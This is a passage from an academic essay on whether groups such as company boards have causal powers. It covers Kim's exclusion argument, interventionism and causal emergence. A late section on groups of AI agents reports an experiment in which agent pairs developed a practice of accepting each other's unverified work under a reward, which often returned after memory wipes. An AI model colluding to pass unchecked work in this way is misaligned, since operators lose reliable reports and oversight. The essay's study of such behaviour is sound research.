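List and Menzies keep the company's organisation fixed and ask what would have happened if the votes had been different, whereas Elder-Vass keeps the people fixed and asks what they could do without the organisation. If the same five people had no company to direct, their unanimous vote to close a plant would not close it.

A comparison of this kind shows only that the organisation makes a difference. Elder-Vass needs the stronger claim that the organised whole *produces* the effect. Hansson Wahlberg (2018), in *Causal powers and social ontology*, illustrates the distinction with Newton's law of gravity. The distance between two bodies affects how strongly they attract each other, but the bodies do the attracting, and the distance is not a power.

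In *Emergence* (2012), Little calls relational emergence "tame" because Elder-Vass's definition also counts the sweetness of sugar and the hardness of bronze as emergent. A stronger kind of emergence would require that nobody could derive a whole's properties from its parts and their arrangement, but Little finds that kind mysterious. He prefers to say that some properties of organisations are stable enough to use in explanations without deriving them from anything more basic, provided we have reason to think individuals' actions underlie them. Kim, who accepted that wholes can have powers their parts lack, could grant all of this and still deny that the board's decision causes anything that the members' exact votes do not.

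### Could the related members be doing all the work?

If the members and their relations fully explain a group's power, it is hard to see why we should add the group as a further cause. Hansson Wahlberg presses this objection by distinguishing two things that having a power "in its own right" could mean:

- The extra-power view: even with the members and their relations exactly as they are, the group can do something beyond what they do together.
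- The identity view: the group's power is just the power that the members have together when, and only when, they are related in this way.

Elder-Vass holds the identity view. Hansson Wahlberg considers this view diluted because no sensible individualist denies that relations between people affect what those people cause. Jon Elster, a prominent individualist, wrote that "interaction is of the essence of social life".

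An extra power would be more interesting, and Hansson Wahlberg gives a possible example. A bath of hot water has slightly more mass than the sum of its particles' individual masses, because the particles are moving relative to one another. If this mass had gravitational effects that were not merely effects of the particles and their motion, the water would have an extra power. He leaves open whether it does, but finds nothing comparable in Elder-Vass's social examples. In a norm circle, people's beliefs and commitments are enough to make them conform, whether or not those people form some further object. A queue works because people standing one behind another lead newcomers to think they should wait their turn.

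He also argues that some supposed effects of organisations are not effects. When a manager signs a letter dismissing an employee, her signature doesn't cause the dismissal, because signing the letter *is* dismissing him. Likewise, the board's vote doesn't cause its decision. But the machines stopping is a separate event that must have a cause.

Elder-Vass had tried to forestall this kind of objection with his redescription principle. He argued that when we explain a power by citing the members and the relations that make them a group, we redescribe the group rather than eliminate it. Hansson Wahlberg took this to mean that a group is identical with its related members, and objected that one thing cannot also be many things.

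Elder-Vass (2014) replied in *Redescription, reduction, and emergence* that this was a misunderstanding. In his view, a group consists of its related members without being identical with them, although the two are "necessarily indistinguishable" in what they can cause. He also asked how individualists could justify treating people, but not groups, as real causes. A person is also a whole made of parts, so an argument that eliminates groups may eliminate individuals too.

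In his rejoinder, *Causally Redundant Social Objects* (2014), Hansson Wahlberg argues that Elder-Vass's clarification makes groups redundant. Suppose two possible worlds contain the same people in the same relations, but these people form a board in only one of them. The board has no power beyond theirs, so we could not find out by experiment which world we live in. We therefore have no reason to believe in the board. If existing requires making a causal difference, the board does not exist.

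As for individuals, Hansson Wahlberg answers that people might have extra powers that groups lack. He offers this only to show that individualism is coherent, and declines to speculate about whether there is evidence for such powers. This is a fair defence of its coherence, but the individualist still needs a reason to prefer members to groups as causes, which is the problem Block raised. Hansson Wahlberg is willing to risk eliminating people as well, unlike most people who say that the members closed the plant.

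### One cause or two?

In both imagined worlds, five people meet under the company's articles, count their votes and send an order that the staff obey. It is unclear what else would have to happen for them to form a board. Hansson Wahlberg sets up the example with Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, though he says his objection does not depend on it. Elder-Vass can reasonably reply that the second world is impossible, since being related in this way is all it takes to form a board.

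The board and these five people are different things, because the board can outlast them. But on the day of the vote, the board's meeting is the same event as those five people meeting under the company's rules, and that event leads to the closure. So "the group" and "the members so related" name one cause here. They would name two if the group had an extra power, but Elder-Vass says it has none.

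If the group and its organised members are one cause, the group's powers are distinct only from those the same people would have if they were not organised. That refutes any attempt to explain the closure by five people's separate wishes, but it does little against the exclusion argument, which already includes the members' interactions among the member-level facts. If they were two causes, the group would make a contribution of its own, but Elder-Vass would then have to show that the members and their relations do not fully explain it.

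Whether to call the single cause social or individual depends partly on how we classify roles, which is disputed. Elder-Vass holds that an explanation that cites roles and relations implicitly cites the group. Zahle, in *How to Circumscribe Individualist Explanations*, argues that Elder-Vass gives no reason for classifying such explanations this way.

### Whose power is it?

Even if an organised group is a cause, the causal power may belong to a group other than the board. Philosophers who believe in causal powers generally take them to be *intrinsic*, meaning that an exact copy of a thing would have the same powers wherever it was. Hansson Wahlberg points out that an exact copy of a police officer, alone on a remote planet, would have no power to arrest anyone. Similarly, a copy of the board on that planet could vote three to two for closure, but it would have no company to direct.

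The economist Tony Lawson, another critical realist, holds that an officer's power of arrest belongs to the whole community. The power could then be intrinsic, but it would not be the officer's. By the same reasoning, the power to close the plant would belong to the company and the legal system around it, not to the board. Lawson also says that a whole can act only through its related members. Hansson Wahlberg concludes from this that a separate power of the community would be redundant.

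A defender of social powers could drop the requirement that they be intrinsic. A key can open a door only if the lock fits, yet most of us would say the key has the power to open it. Hansson Wahlberg answers that critical realists usually claim to follow Harré, who did require powers to be intrinsic, and that nobody has explained what an extrinsic power to produce effects would be. He also thinks ordinary statements about abilities don't need such powers. "The board can close the plant" may be true simply because the plant would close if the board voted for it. Company law, the articles of association and an obedient staff can all help make that conditional true. This account of the statement is plausible, but it replaces the power to produce effects with a conditional much like the ones in List and Menzies's test.

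Little's *Social powers* (2014) still uses the word "power", but in a weaker sense. He holds that structures acquire their powers by shaping what individuals think and giving them incentives, and that these powers depend on properties that can change. On this reading, Elder-Vass's four elements are still a useful guide to what to investigate. The staff might stop carrying out the board's decisions next month even though its five members vote as they always have. The explanation would then probably lie in the roles and norms around the members. For example, the managers might now answer to a new owner.

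## Can a collective decision cause its members' behaviour?

A board closes a plant by getting people to do things, and some of those people may sit on the board. Suppose the third member, who voted no on Monday, is also the company's lawyer. On Tuesday she drafts the closure notice and, if asked why, says she did it because the board decided to close the plant. If she is right, this is *downward causation*, in which a group-level state causes a member-level event.

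Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, sees nothing odd in large things affecting small ones. If he dropped his one-kilogram vase out of the window, it would scatter air molecules that were never part of it. What worries him is *reflexive* downward causation, in which a whole affects its own parts. The lawyer's case is reflexive, because she belongs to the board. It matters a great deal, however, when the effect happens:

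- Synchronic downward causation: a group state acts on the member states that realize it at that same moment. For example, the decision to close causes the fourth member's yes vote as she casts it.
- Diachronic downward causation: a group state acts on what members do later. For example, Monday's decision causes the lawyer to draft a notice on Tuesday.

### From one group decision to the next

Claiming only that group states cause other group states does not avoid the question of whether they cause members' behaviour, because Kim's argument about Jennie's plan to go to the shop applies to groups as well. Suppose Monday's decision leads the board to decide on Thursday to sell the plant's machinery. On Kim's reasoning, Monday's decision can cause Thursday's only by causing Thursday's votes. Kim generalizes this into the principle that causing any property above the lowest level requires causing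 the conditions from which it arises. For example, a sculptor makes a piece of marble beautiful by giving it the right shape, and a bee sting causes pain by making certain nerve fibres fire.

Campbell replies that Kim's own views about explanation remove the need for this step. Kim allowed an event to have two complete explanations if one of them depends on the other. The two explanations are connected here because Monday's votes fix Monday's decision and also lead to Thursday's votes. So we could accept that Monday's decision caused Thursday's decision without adding that it caused any votes.

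That may work for some higher-level properties, but it seems strained for a board. Members who vote to sell the machinery will probably give Monday's decision as their reason. It would be strange if that decision led to Thursday's without affecting anyone's vote.

### Kim's circularity objection

Kim rejects synchronic downward causation using his causal-power actuality principle. A thing can exercise a power at a given moment only if it already has, at that moment, the property that gives it the power. Suppose Monday's three-to-two decision causes the fourth member's yes vote at the moment of voting. Then her vote is not already in place when the decision acts on her. But without her vote there are only two yes votes, so the decision does not yet exist and cannot cause her to vote yes.

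In a unanimous roll call of five, the fifth member might well vote yes because the first four, who already form a majority, have done so. That influence is diachronic, because the majority existed before the fifth vote. If all five members raise their hands at once, nobody is responding to the result.

Kim admits that someone could give up his principle and accept the circle. The brain scientist Roger Sperry compared the mind to an eddy that carries drops of water along. Kim answers that an eddy is just water molecules moving in a certain pattern, so it's hard to see what the eddy could add to their motion at that moment.

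Amin's *The Philosopher's Error* defends simultaneous influence by appealing to *constraints*, which limit a process without triggering it, as riverbanks limit where a river flows. Amin cites a study in which moving from one pattern of activity to another took less energy in a model of the brain's actual wiring than in a randomized network. Symons's *Emergence and Reflexive Downward* also answers Kim by looking at how structural relations affect the powers of a thing's parts.

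The board's voting rule fits both ideas, because it determines what effect a raised hand can have. But the rule was in force before the meeting and is not the decision. On the account Amin adopts, constraints are also external to the process they limit, whereas the decision consists of the votes. So even if constraints show that an organization shapes its members' conduct, they don't show that a decision acts on the votes that make it up.

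### Why a day's delay is not enough

The diachronic kind avoids the circle because Tuesday's drafting is not among the votes that made up Monday's decision. Kim thinks such cases are very common. When a man falls off a ladder and breaks his arm, nobody finds it paradoxical that the movement of his whole body affected a part of it.

But the exclusion argument still applies. If the decision was sufficient for the drafting, so were Monday's votes, and Kim asks why the votes alone couldn't have caused it. We can't reply that the votes caused the decision, which then caused the drafting, because the votes make up the decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exclusion principle is limited to causes that occur at the same time in order to exempt causal chains. The votes and the decision do occur at the same time, so this exemption doesn't cover them.

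Kim adds that the votes exclude the decision as a cause even if a cause is just something without which the effect would not have happened. This is doubtful if "the votes" means exactly how each member voted, because the lawyer would have drafted the same notice after a four-to-one vote.

### The lawyer who voted no

Three things could have caused the lawyer to draft the notice: the board's decision to close, her belief that the board made that decision, and the exact list of votes. To separate them, suppose that the members vote on paper and the chair emails everyone the result without saying how each member voted. The lawyer drafts a notice whenever she believes that the board has decided to close.

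| What happens | Does the board decide to close? | Does she believe it did? | Does she draft the notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual case: three votes to two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fifth member also votes yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She votes yes herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fourth member votes no | No | No | No |
| The votes are as in the actual case, but the chair reports that the motion failed | Yes | No | No |
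| The fourth member votes no, but the chair reports that the motion passed | No | Yes | Yes |

Changing the list while keeping a majority makes no difference to what she does. Changing her own vote makes no difference either, so her wishes about the plant don't explain the notice. Her willingness to act on a decision she opposed does help explain it, and she may be willing because she belongs to a norm circle that expects members to respect the result.

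In the actual case, the board's decision to close causes the chair's conduct through her belief about the result. She holds that belief because the board decided to close, and if it had decided otherwise, she would normally have learned that. When she gets the result wrong, her conduct follows her mistaken belief, but this does not show that the decision does nothing when she gets it right. A false fire alarm empties a building as well as a true one does, but when there is a fire, the fire still causes people to leave.

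The mistaken report that the motion passed also shows that the lawyer's belief can be about the board without the board having helped to cause what she did. In that case she acts on a decision that nobody made, and the chair's mistake explains the notice.

Whether the decision counts as a cause of the lawyer's action therefore depends on how reliably she hears about it. If the chair often invented results, situations with false reports would count as relevantly similar to the actual one. The decision would then fail List and Menzies's test, and the lawyer would be responding to the chair rather than to the board.

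In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes a test for whether two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. It must be possible to set each to any of its values, whatever the value of the other. The decision and the belief pass because all four combinations appear in the table, but the decision and the exact list of votes fail because, under a fixed majority rule, three yes votes can't occur without a decision to close. So the belief is an effect of the decision, and only the votes compete with the decision in the way that worried Kim.

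The chair's email favours the decision over the exact list of votes as the cause of the lawyer's action. The chair saw which papers were marked yes, but would have sent the same email for any of the 16 majorities, so the email gave the lawyer no information about which majority it was. These majorities form what Ellis (2011), in *Top-down causation and emergence*, calls an equivalence class, a set of lower-level states that all correspond to one higher-level state. Ellis treats such classes as a key feature of top-down causation. Woodward requires that all, or nearly all, realizers of a higher-level cause have the same effect. The decision would not meet this condition if the lawyer, like the staff who deferred to the treasurer, acted only on majorities that included one particular member.

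Every link in the chain is still an individual's action. This fits the view, which Little attributes to analytical sociologists in *Are there meso-level social causes?* (2012), that social causation always works through individuals' actions. Little himself argues in *Downward causation* (2018) that individuals generate all social phenomena but that social arrangements still have real effects on individuals. The lawyer's case supports him, because the notice depends on what the board decided even though we can trace it from person to person without a gap.

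### Craver and Bechtel's proposal

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, try to keep explanations like the lawyer's without allowing any causation between levels. They count one thing as being at a lower level than another if it is a component of the mechanism by which the other does something. They argue that a whole and its components overlap too much to be cause and effect. On their view, apparent top-down causation is a combination of ordinary causation at a single level and *constitution*, the non-causal relation in which components make up a whole.

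For example, when Hal starts a game of tennis, his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. His playing partly consists of nerve signals to his muscles, and these signals cause the muscle cells to burn energy and then to break down glucose. The game seems to act on the cells because it includes these signals, but it has no effect on them beyond that of the signals.

In a simpler example, Ignatius pushes a cart full of hot dogs to the corner. The hot dogs arrive because the cart does, so paying him once for moving the cart and again for moving the hot dogs would be paying twice for the same work.

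Applied to the company, the proposal allows two analyses of Tuesday's notice:

- Constitution first: the votes make up Monday's decision. They also cause the chair's email, which causes the lawyer's belief, which causes her to draft the notice.
- Causation first: the company's decision on Monday causes the company to start closing the plant on Tuesday. The lawyer's drafting is part of what starting to close the plant consists of.

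An individualist will prefer the first, in which all the causation is between individuals. The second keeps the decision as a cause. Craver and Bechtel's own examples include both patterns. They trace Hal's glucose use through his cells, but they say that for the cart we gain nothing, and lose a good deal, by describing the causes part by part. They assume without argument that higher-level causes exist. So the proposal removes the apparent circularity, but it doesn't settle whether the decision causes anything that Monday's votes don't already cause.

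### Do we need to translate downward causation away?

Eronen (2013) objects in *No Levels, No Problems* that Craver and Bechtel rely on same-level causation but cannot say when two things are at the same level. In their theory, parts of two different components are neither at the same level nor at different levels. Yet one such part can affect another. In the retina, for example, glutamate molecules from one cell bind to receptors on another. Likewise, a clerk in a company's legal department can email a technician at the plant, which is a different part of the company.

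If we instead put all the direct components of a mechanism at one level, the light-catching segment of a retinal cell would be at the same level as a single sodium ion, which is at least ten million times smaller. A company's largest division might similarly share a level with its only lawyer.

Eronen would drop levels and keep two simpler ideas: that wholes don't cause changes in their own parts, and that things of very different sizes can affect each other. He adds that Kim's exclusion argument doesn't depend on levels, because it requires only two competing causes. His objection is correct, but Craver and Bechtel could accept most of his revision and still deny that the board's decision caused the lawyer to do anything.

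Woodward objects, more damagingly, that parts and wholes are things, whereas causes and effects are variables, meaning features that can take different values. The lawyer is part of the board, but her drafting on Tuesday is not part of Monday's decision. In his main example, a nerve cell, channels in the membrane let charged particles through more or less easily depending on the voltage across the whole membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp to fix that voltage from outside, and the currents through the channels changed as their model predicted. A feature of the whole membrane therefore affected a feature of the channels, which are parts of it.

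Craver and Bechtel also object that influence between levels runs both ways, whereas causation has a direction. Woodward replies that two causal relations can run in opposite directions. A monkey's rank in its troop affects its serotonin level, and a drug that raises its serotonin also raises its rank. A board and its members can affect each other in the same way. The lawyer's notice might provoke a strike that leads the board to reverse its decision on Friday, but neither decision acts on the votes that make it up.

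If Woodward is right, we can still analyse the lawyer's case as Craver and Bechtel suggest, but we don't have to, because the overlap between a board and its members is no reason to deny that Monday's decision caused Tuesday's notice.

### The sense that group attitudes require

A defender of group attitudes needs only diachronic downward causation. On List and Pettit's account, a company's aims and decisions have to guide what it does, which they can do by changing how its members act afterwards. The account does not require a decision to cause the votes that realize it.

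Some defenders also want the decision to have causal powers that the votes and the voting rule lack. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, sees no problem with diachronic downward causation, even by emergent properties. But this helps those defenders only if groups have emergent properties, and nothing about Monday's vote suggests that they do.

Kim thinks a higher-level property can cause lower-level events only if it reduces to lower-level properties, in which case it is no longer really higher-level. He suggests treating levels as levels of description instead. We could then say that one cause has two descriptions, "the board decided to close the plant" and "at least three members voted yes under majority rule". Kim thinks this might save downward causal *explanation*, even if not downward causation, and that such explanation may be all we need.

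This seems about right for a single vote. But if the lawyer spends years filing weak lawsuits because of the company's hostile policy towards a rival, the group-level description of the cause may be the only one anybody can give.

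## Intervening on a group: the fat-handedness problem

We might try to test whether a board's decision closes a plant by changing the decision and seeing whether the plant still closes. Woodward based his theory of causation, *interventionism*, on such experiments. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. Several philosophers hoped this theory would answer Kim. But under a fixed voting rule, nobody can change a board's decision without changing someone's vote, and the votes may themselves affect the plant. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that interventionism therefore leads to Kim's conclusion.

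### What counts as an intervention

When the air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows. To find out whether the needle causes the storm, we can push it down by hand. Woodward sets four conditions that a variable I (here, the push) must meet to be an intervention on X (the needle's position) with respect to Y (the storm):

1. I causes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes. While someone holds the needle, the air pressure has no effect on it.
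3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X. The push must not stir up the weather in some other way.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X. The experimenter must not push the needle down mainly on days when the pressure is low.

X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every other variable in the set stays fixed. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, so the needle doesn't cause storms.

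An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes X and also, by another route, other things that may affect Y. Suppose the owner gets the board to vote for closure by threatening to sack anyone who votes to keep the plant open. The manager may hear of the threat and close the plant whatever the board decides. The owner could avoid this by persuading the members in private, but would still have to change their votes.

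### Baumgartner's exclusion argument

Baumgartner's argument is about minds and brains. For the board, it goes like this:

1. The votes are a cause of the closure.
2. The decision is distinct from the votes, which make it up without causing it. So the votes do not affect the plant by first causing the decision.
3. Anything that changes the decision also changes the votes.
4. So anything that changes the decision also affects the plant by a route that bypasses the decision, which Woodward's third and fourth conditions forbid.
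5. So nobody can intervene on the decision with respect to the closure, and the decision does not cause it.

Leaving the votes out of our model doesn't solve the problem, because Woodward's definition of an intervention covers all the causes of the effect, including those we don't model. Fazzini (2025), in *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism*, summarises the problem for minds by saying that every intervention on the mind is fat-handed, since mental properties supervene on physical ones.

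The argument assumes less than Kim's. It requires only that the votes be a cause of the closure, not a sufficient one, and it has no premise ruling out overdetermination. Bennett's defence against the charge of overdetermination therefore doesn't answer this argument.

Gebharter (2017), in *Causal exclusion without physical completeness and no overdetermination*, reaches a similar result with causal Bayes nets, which combine diagrams of causal arrows with probabilities. In his test, an arrow from the decision to the closure represents a causal contribution only if the decision still affects the chance of closure once we know the closure's other direct causes. Suppose the staff carry out 90 per cent of the board's decisions to close plants. Once we know how all five members voted, we can work out the decision, so learning it cannot change our estimate of the chance of closure.

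In a model with only these three variables, however, the votes fail the same test. Once we know that the board has decided to close the plant, the chance of closure is 90 per cent whoever voted for it. A test that counts neither the votes nor the decision as a cause seems unsuited to variables related in this way. Stern and Eva (2020) explain why in *Antireductionist Interventionism*. The standard rules for these diagrams attribute every correlation to causes, whereas a supervening variable correlates with its base without either causing the other. They think Gebharter's argument depends on contentious assumptions about which variables belong in the same model.

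### Woodward's amendment

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. He amends the definition of an intervention so that intervening on a supervening variable may also change the variables it supervenes on, and may affect the outcome through them. An intervention on the board's decision may therefore change the votes, but it must not also frighten the manager, because the decision does not supervene on the manager's fears. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that realizers are not confounders, which are outside factors that could produce a misleading correlation.

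This matches how scientists work. Researchers testing a drug cannot give patients the drug without its ingredients, but they do not conclude that the drug does nothing. On the amended definition, the board's decision causes the closure, because getting three members to vote yes closes the plant.

But the amendment may count too many things as causes. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, imagines a court that convicts only if all three of its judges vote to convict. The first judge gets nervous whenever she votes to convict, and nobody tells her the verdict, so her nervousness comes from her vote and not from the verdict. Yet one way to change the verdict is to change her vote, which also changes how nervous she is. Since the amendment requires only that *some* intervention of this kind exist, the verdict counts as a cause of her nervousness. The same mistake could lead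 us to credit a board with an effect of one member's vote.

Blanchard examines two other repairs and finds that each leads back to one problem or the other. Thomas Polger and his colleagues would judge an intervention only relative to the variables in the model, so we could intervene on the decision by leaving out the votes. But if we could leave out any variable, we could omit air pressure and conclude that barometers cause storms. A model must therefore include common causes. If the votes have to be included for the same reason, the decision is excluded again. If they don't, the verdict again counts as a cause of the judge's nervousness.

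Lei Zhong instead compares the decision with one exact list of votes, which is either present or absent. We can keep that list absent and still change the decision, because there are 15 other majorities and the plant closes under each of them. But if the model has a separate variable for each member's vote, we can't change the decision while holding all five fixed.

Blanchard thinks the most promising solution would be a principled account of when an intervention on a whole may change its parts. Experimenters can often make some progress without such an account by holding one vote fixed and using the others to change the result. If the first judge always votes to convict while her colleagues vary their votes, the verdict will change without any change in her nerves.

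### Could an experiment show that the decision is idle?

In a later paper, Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, accepts that the amended definition allows higher-level causes but denies that experiments could then provide evidence for them. Compare two hypotheses about the chair's email announcing the result:

- Both the votes and the decision cause the chair to send it.
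- Only the votes do, and the decision is idle.

The hypotheses disagree only about what would happen if the decision changed while its realizer stayed the same. That change is impossible, so they predict the same result for every experiment anyone could perform. Changing the voting rule doesn't help distinguish them, because the rule is then part of the realizer, and the two hypotheses become a single hypothesis about the votes and the rule together.

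Yet the amended definition always favours the first hypothesis. Baumgartner suggests this might be a claim about the world, that there are no idle supervening properties, but then it assumes what Kim denies. Or it might be a convention about how to draw causal diagrams, but a convention of using as few arrows as possible would always favour the second hypothesis. Woodward, whose position is close to the convention reading, holds that causal structures differ only if interventions would have different effects in them, so the two diagrams represent the same structure.

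Baumgartner also rejects the comparison with drugs. Medical researchers assume that a drug cures people *through* its chemistry, so they don't have to consider a second cause. Someone who thinks a group has causal powers of its own cannot make the same assumption about the group's decision and its members' votes, and must explain why the votes could not be responsible for the whole effect. Even on the amended definition, the decision would directly affect only the first event outside the votes, such as the email, and would affect anything later only through that event.

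This is a good objection to any attempt to show by experiment that groups have powers beyond those of their organised members. It is a much weaker objection to the ordinary claim that the decision closed the plant. If the decision is just the fact that at least three members voted yes under the rule, it resembles the drug, and there is no second cause to rule out.

Although we can't change the decision while holding the votes fixed, we can change the votes while holding the decision fixed. For example, swapping the third and fourth members' votes preserves the majority. If the plant still closes, the closure did not depend on that exact list of votes. Experiments can therefore identify which facts about the members matter, but not whether there is a further group-level cause in addition to those facts.

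### When the same change has different effects

Woodward supports his amendment with another comparison, which Baumgartner traces to Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL). Nobody could change the total while holding both kinds fixed, but that is no reason to think the total has no effects.

The example also shows a different problem, which the amendment does not solve. As *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts, researchers once put patients on diets that raised or lowered their total cholesterol to see how this affected heart disease. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The current view is that LDL makes heart disease more likely and HDL makes it less likely, so the result depends on which of the two a diet raises.

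*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) illustrates this with invented numbers. One unit of LDL and no HDL gives a 90 per cent chance of heart disease, whereas one unit of HDL and no LDL gives a 10 per cent chance. Total cholesterol is one unit in both cases, so "set total cholesterol to one unit" is an *ambiguous manipulation*, meaning that it can be carried out in several ways with different effects.

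"Make the board decide to close the plant" can be ambiguous in the same way. Under the plain rule, the staff act on any majority, but under the treasurer's arrangement they close the plant only if the majority includes the first member, the treasurer. The table divides the 32 lists of votes by her vote and the board's decision.

| Treasurer's vote | Board's decision | Number of lists | Plant under the plain rule | Plant under the treasurer's arrangement |
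| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Close | 11 | Closes | Closes |
| No | Close | 5 | Closes | Stays open |
| Yes | Keep open | 5 | Stays open | Stays open |
| No | Keep open | 11 | Stays open | Stays open |

Forcing a majority closes the plant in all 16 cases under the plain rule and in 11 of the 16 under the treasurer's arrangement.

The chance that a majority closes the plant depends on how the majority is formed. It is 11 in 16 only if someone picks one of the 16 possible majorities at random, which is not how people usually change a board's mind. If all five members are opposed and a lobbyist persuades three of them at random, the treasurer is among them in 6 of the 10 possible trios, so the chance is 60 per cent. If the second member already supports closure and the lobbyist persuades two of the other four at random, it is 50 per cent. If he persuades everyone, the plant is certain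 to close, and if he avoids the treasurer because she is stubborn, it is certain to stay open.

The decision still counts as a cause on Woodward's definition, since some ways of changing it change what happens to the plant. But Marras and Yli-Vakkuri suggest that a good causal explanation should also specify *how* the effect would change with the cause, for example by an equation. No equation can do that here, because the same decision sometimes closes the plant and sometimes doesn't.

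*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that many everyday claims about large-scale variables have this defect, and that even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on which actions are available. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a version of the cholesterol example in which no causal diagram fits total cholesterol and heart disease, whichever way the arrow points. These worries seem to apply to a company's "morale" or "culture", which managers can change in many ways, but they are less serious for a board whose staff follow a clear rule.

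### When a group-level model is exact

Computer scientists who study *causal abstraction* have made this problem precise. A causal abstraction replaces a detailed model with a simpler one that should still give the right answers about interventions. Let τ be the function that assigns a group-level state to each member-level state. For the board, τ takes a list of five votes and returns "close" or "keep open". If v and w are two lists and Y is the plant's fate, the simpler model can be exact only if

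τ(v) = τ(w) implies that Y has the same probabilities whether we set the votes to v or to w.

Under the plain rule, the board meets this condition, because all 16 lists with a yes majority close the plant and the other 16 keep it open. The board fails the condition under the treasurer's arrangement, because the plant closes if the first, second and fourth members vote yes but stays open if the second, third and fourth do, although τ returns "close" for both. Total cholesterol fails for the same reason. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) treats the conflicting results of real studies as a sign that total cholesterol is an invalid abstraction.

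There are two ways to repair the board's model. The first is to change τ so that it returns "close" only for a majority that includes the treasurer. Having such a majority is also the property that passed the difference-making test.

The second is to limit the interventions that the model covers. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how to carry out each high-level intervention at the lower level. A model of total cholesterol might do well if it covers only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. Likewise, the original τ is exact if lobbyists always secure the treasurer's vote first. Of the 16 lists in which she votes yes, the 11 with a yes majority close the plant and the other five don't. But the model would mislead anyone who tried another approach.

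Exactness also depends on which effects we include. If we include the minutes, which record how each member voted, the decision alone is no longer enough, even under the plain rule.

An exact group-level model is useful because it lets us ignore who voted which way without making mistakes about the effects it covers. But Kim could accept that the model is exact and still say the votes do all the causing.

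### Changing a group of AI agents

Operators of AI agents can intervene on groups of those agents far more easily than anyone can intervene on a company. Suppose five agents exchange messages, then vote on whether to close the plant, and a simple program counts the votes and acts on the result. The operator could change this group in at least four ways.

| Change | What the operator alters directly | What this may alter in turn | A route that could bypass the vote |
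| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new shared goal | All five prompts | Messages, votes and the decision | Agents elsewhere in the plant read the same goal and act on it |
| Four yes votes required | The voting rule | The decision, and the votes too if the agents know the rule | Plant staff learn of the new rule and become more cautious |
| Fewer communication links | Who can message whom | What each agent knows, then the votes and the decision | Warnings no longer reach the people who run the plant |
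| A new prompt for one agent | One prompt | Its messages and vote, and perhaps the other agents' votes | The agent has its own access to the plant's controls |

Changing the voting rule is the cleanest of these interventions if the agents don't know about the change. Their votes stay the same, and the decision changes only on the ten lists with exactly three yes votes, so the operator can use those lists to check whether the program acts on the votes or the decision. If the agents do know, they may vote differently because of the new rule, and the experiment then tests two changes at once.

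The effects of giving a group a new shared goal are much harder to interpret. Five agents that receive the same instruction may understand it differently, so one goal can lead to many lists of votes. Any new prompt may also change how an agent behaves, whatever goal it contains. A sensible control would be to reword the prompts of a second group without changing its goal.

Changing one agent's prompt can have a large effect on that agent and none on the group. If five agents decide by majority vote without communicating, one agent's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes. An operator who looks only at the group's decision could therefore wrongly conclude that the new prompt did nothing.

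Changes to a network can also alter several things at once. When Alisch and colleagues restricted their agents to a public feed, they removed both private messages and group workspaces, so we can't tell from the comparison which loss changed the network.

Cahyono's experiment with pairs of agents is a real case of ambiguous manipulation. An operator could break up a pair's practice of accepting unverified work by wiping one agent's memory or both agents' memories. Either would end the practice temporarily, but with two of the three models, if the reward continued, the practice came back much more often after a single wipe than after a double wipe.

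There were few runs, but Cahyono restarted the pairs from saved histories, so differences in how they first developed the practice probably don't explain the result. "The practice has stopped" is therefore too coarse a description to predict whether it will return. A better model would also include how many of the agents remember it, just as a better model of heart disease separates LDL from HDL. An operator can check for this problem in advance by producing the same group-level state in several ways and seeing whether the same things happen next.

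## Measuring causal emergence in collectives of agents

A group-level model can be exact and still add no information to a list of the votes. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a coarse description can sometimes carry more causal information than the detailed description it summarizes. In 2013, he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi called this *causal emergence* and proposed a way to measure it. If the measure works, we could calculate how much a board's decisions matter. Researchers have begun to calculate related scores for groups of AI agents.

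### Effective information

The measure rests on an imaginary experiment, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes in detail. We set a system to each of its n possible states equally often and record which state comes next. *Effective information* (EI) is the number of bits that the first state then carries about the next one:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability distribution over next states after we set the system to state i, and p̄ is the average of these distributions over all n states. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which measures how far p departs from q. So a state contributes more to EI the more that setting it changes what we should expect next. A switch that turns a bulb on and off has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that each give a different brightness has an EI of 8 bits.

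Hoel makes a coarse description by merging some of the detailed states, and gives each merged state the same weight. Setting the system to a merged state means setting it to each detailed state inside it equally often. Causal emergence occurs if the coarse description has more effective information (EI) than the detailed one.

A coarse description has fewer states and so a lower maximum EI, but its actual EI may still be higher if merging states removes noise or overlap. In one of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. The first seven lead at random to one another, and the eighth always leads to itself. The detailed description has an EI of 0.55 bits, because it makes no difference which of the first seven states we choose. If we merge those seven, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, and EI rises to 1 bit.

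### Calculating it for the board

EI relates a system's state to its own next state, so the board example needs the extra assumption that every member adopts the board's decision as her own position after each vote. The next list of votes is then either five yeses or five noes.

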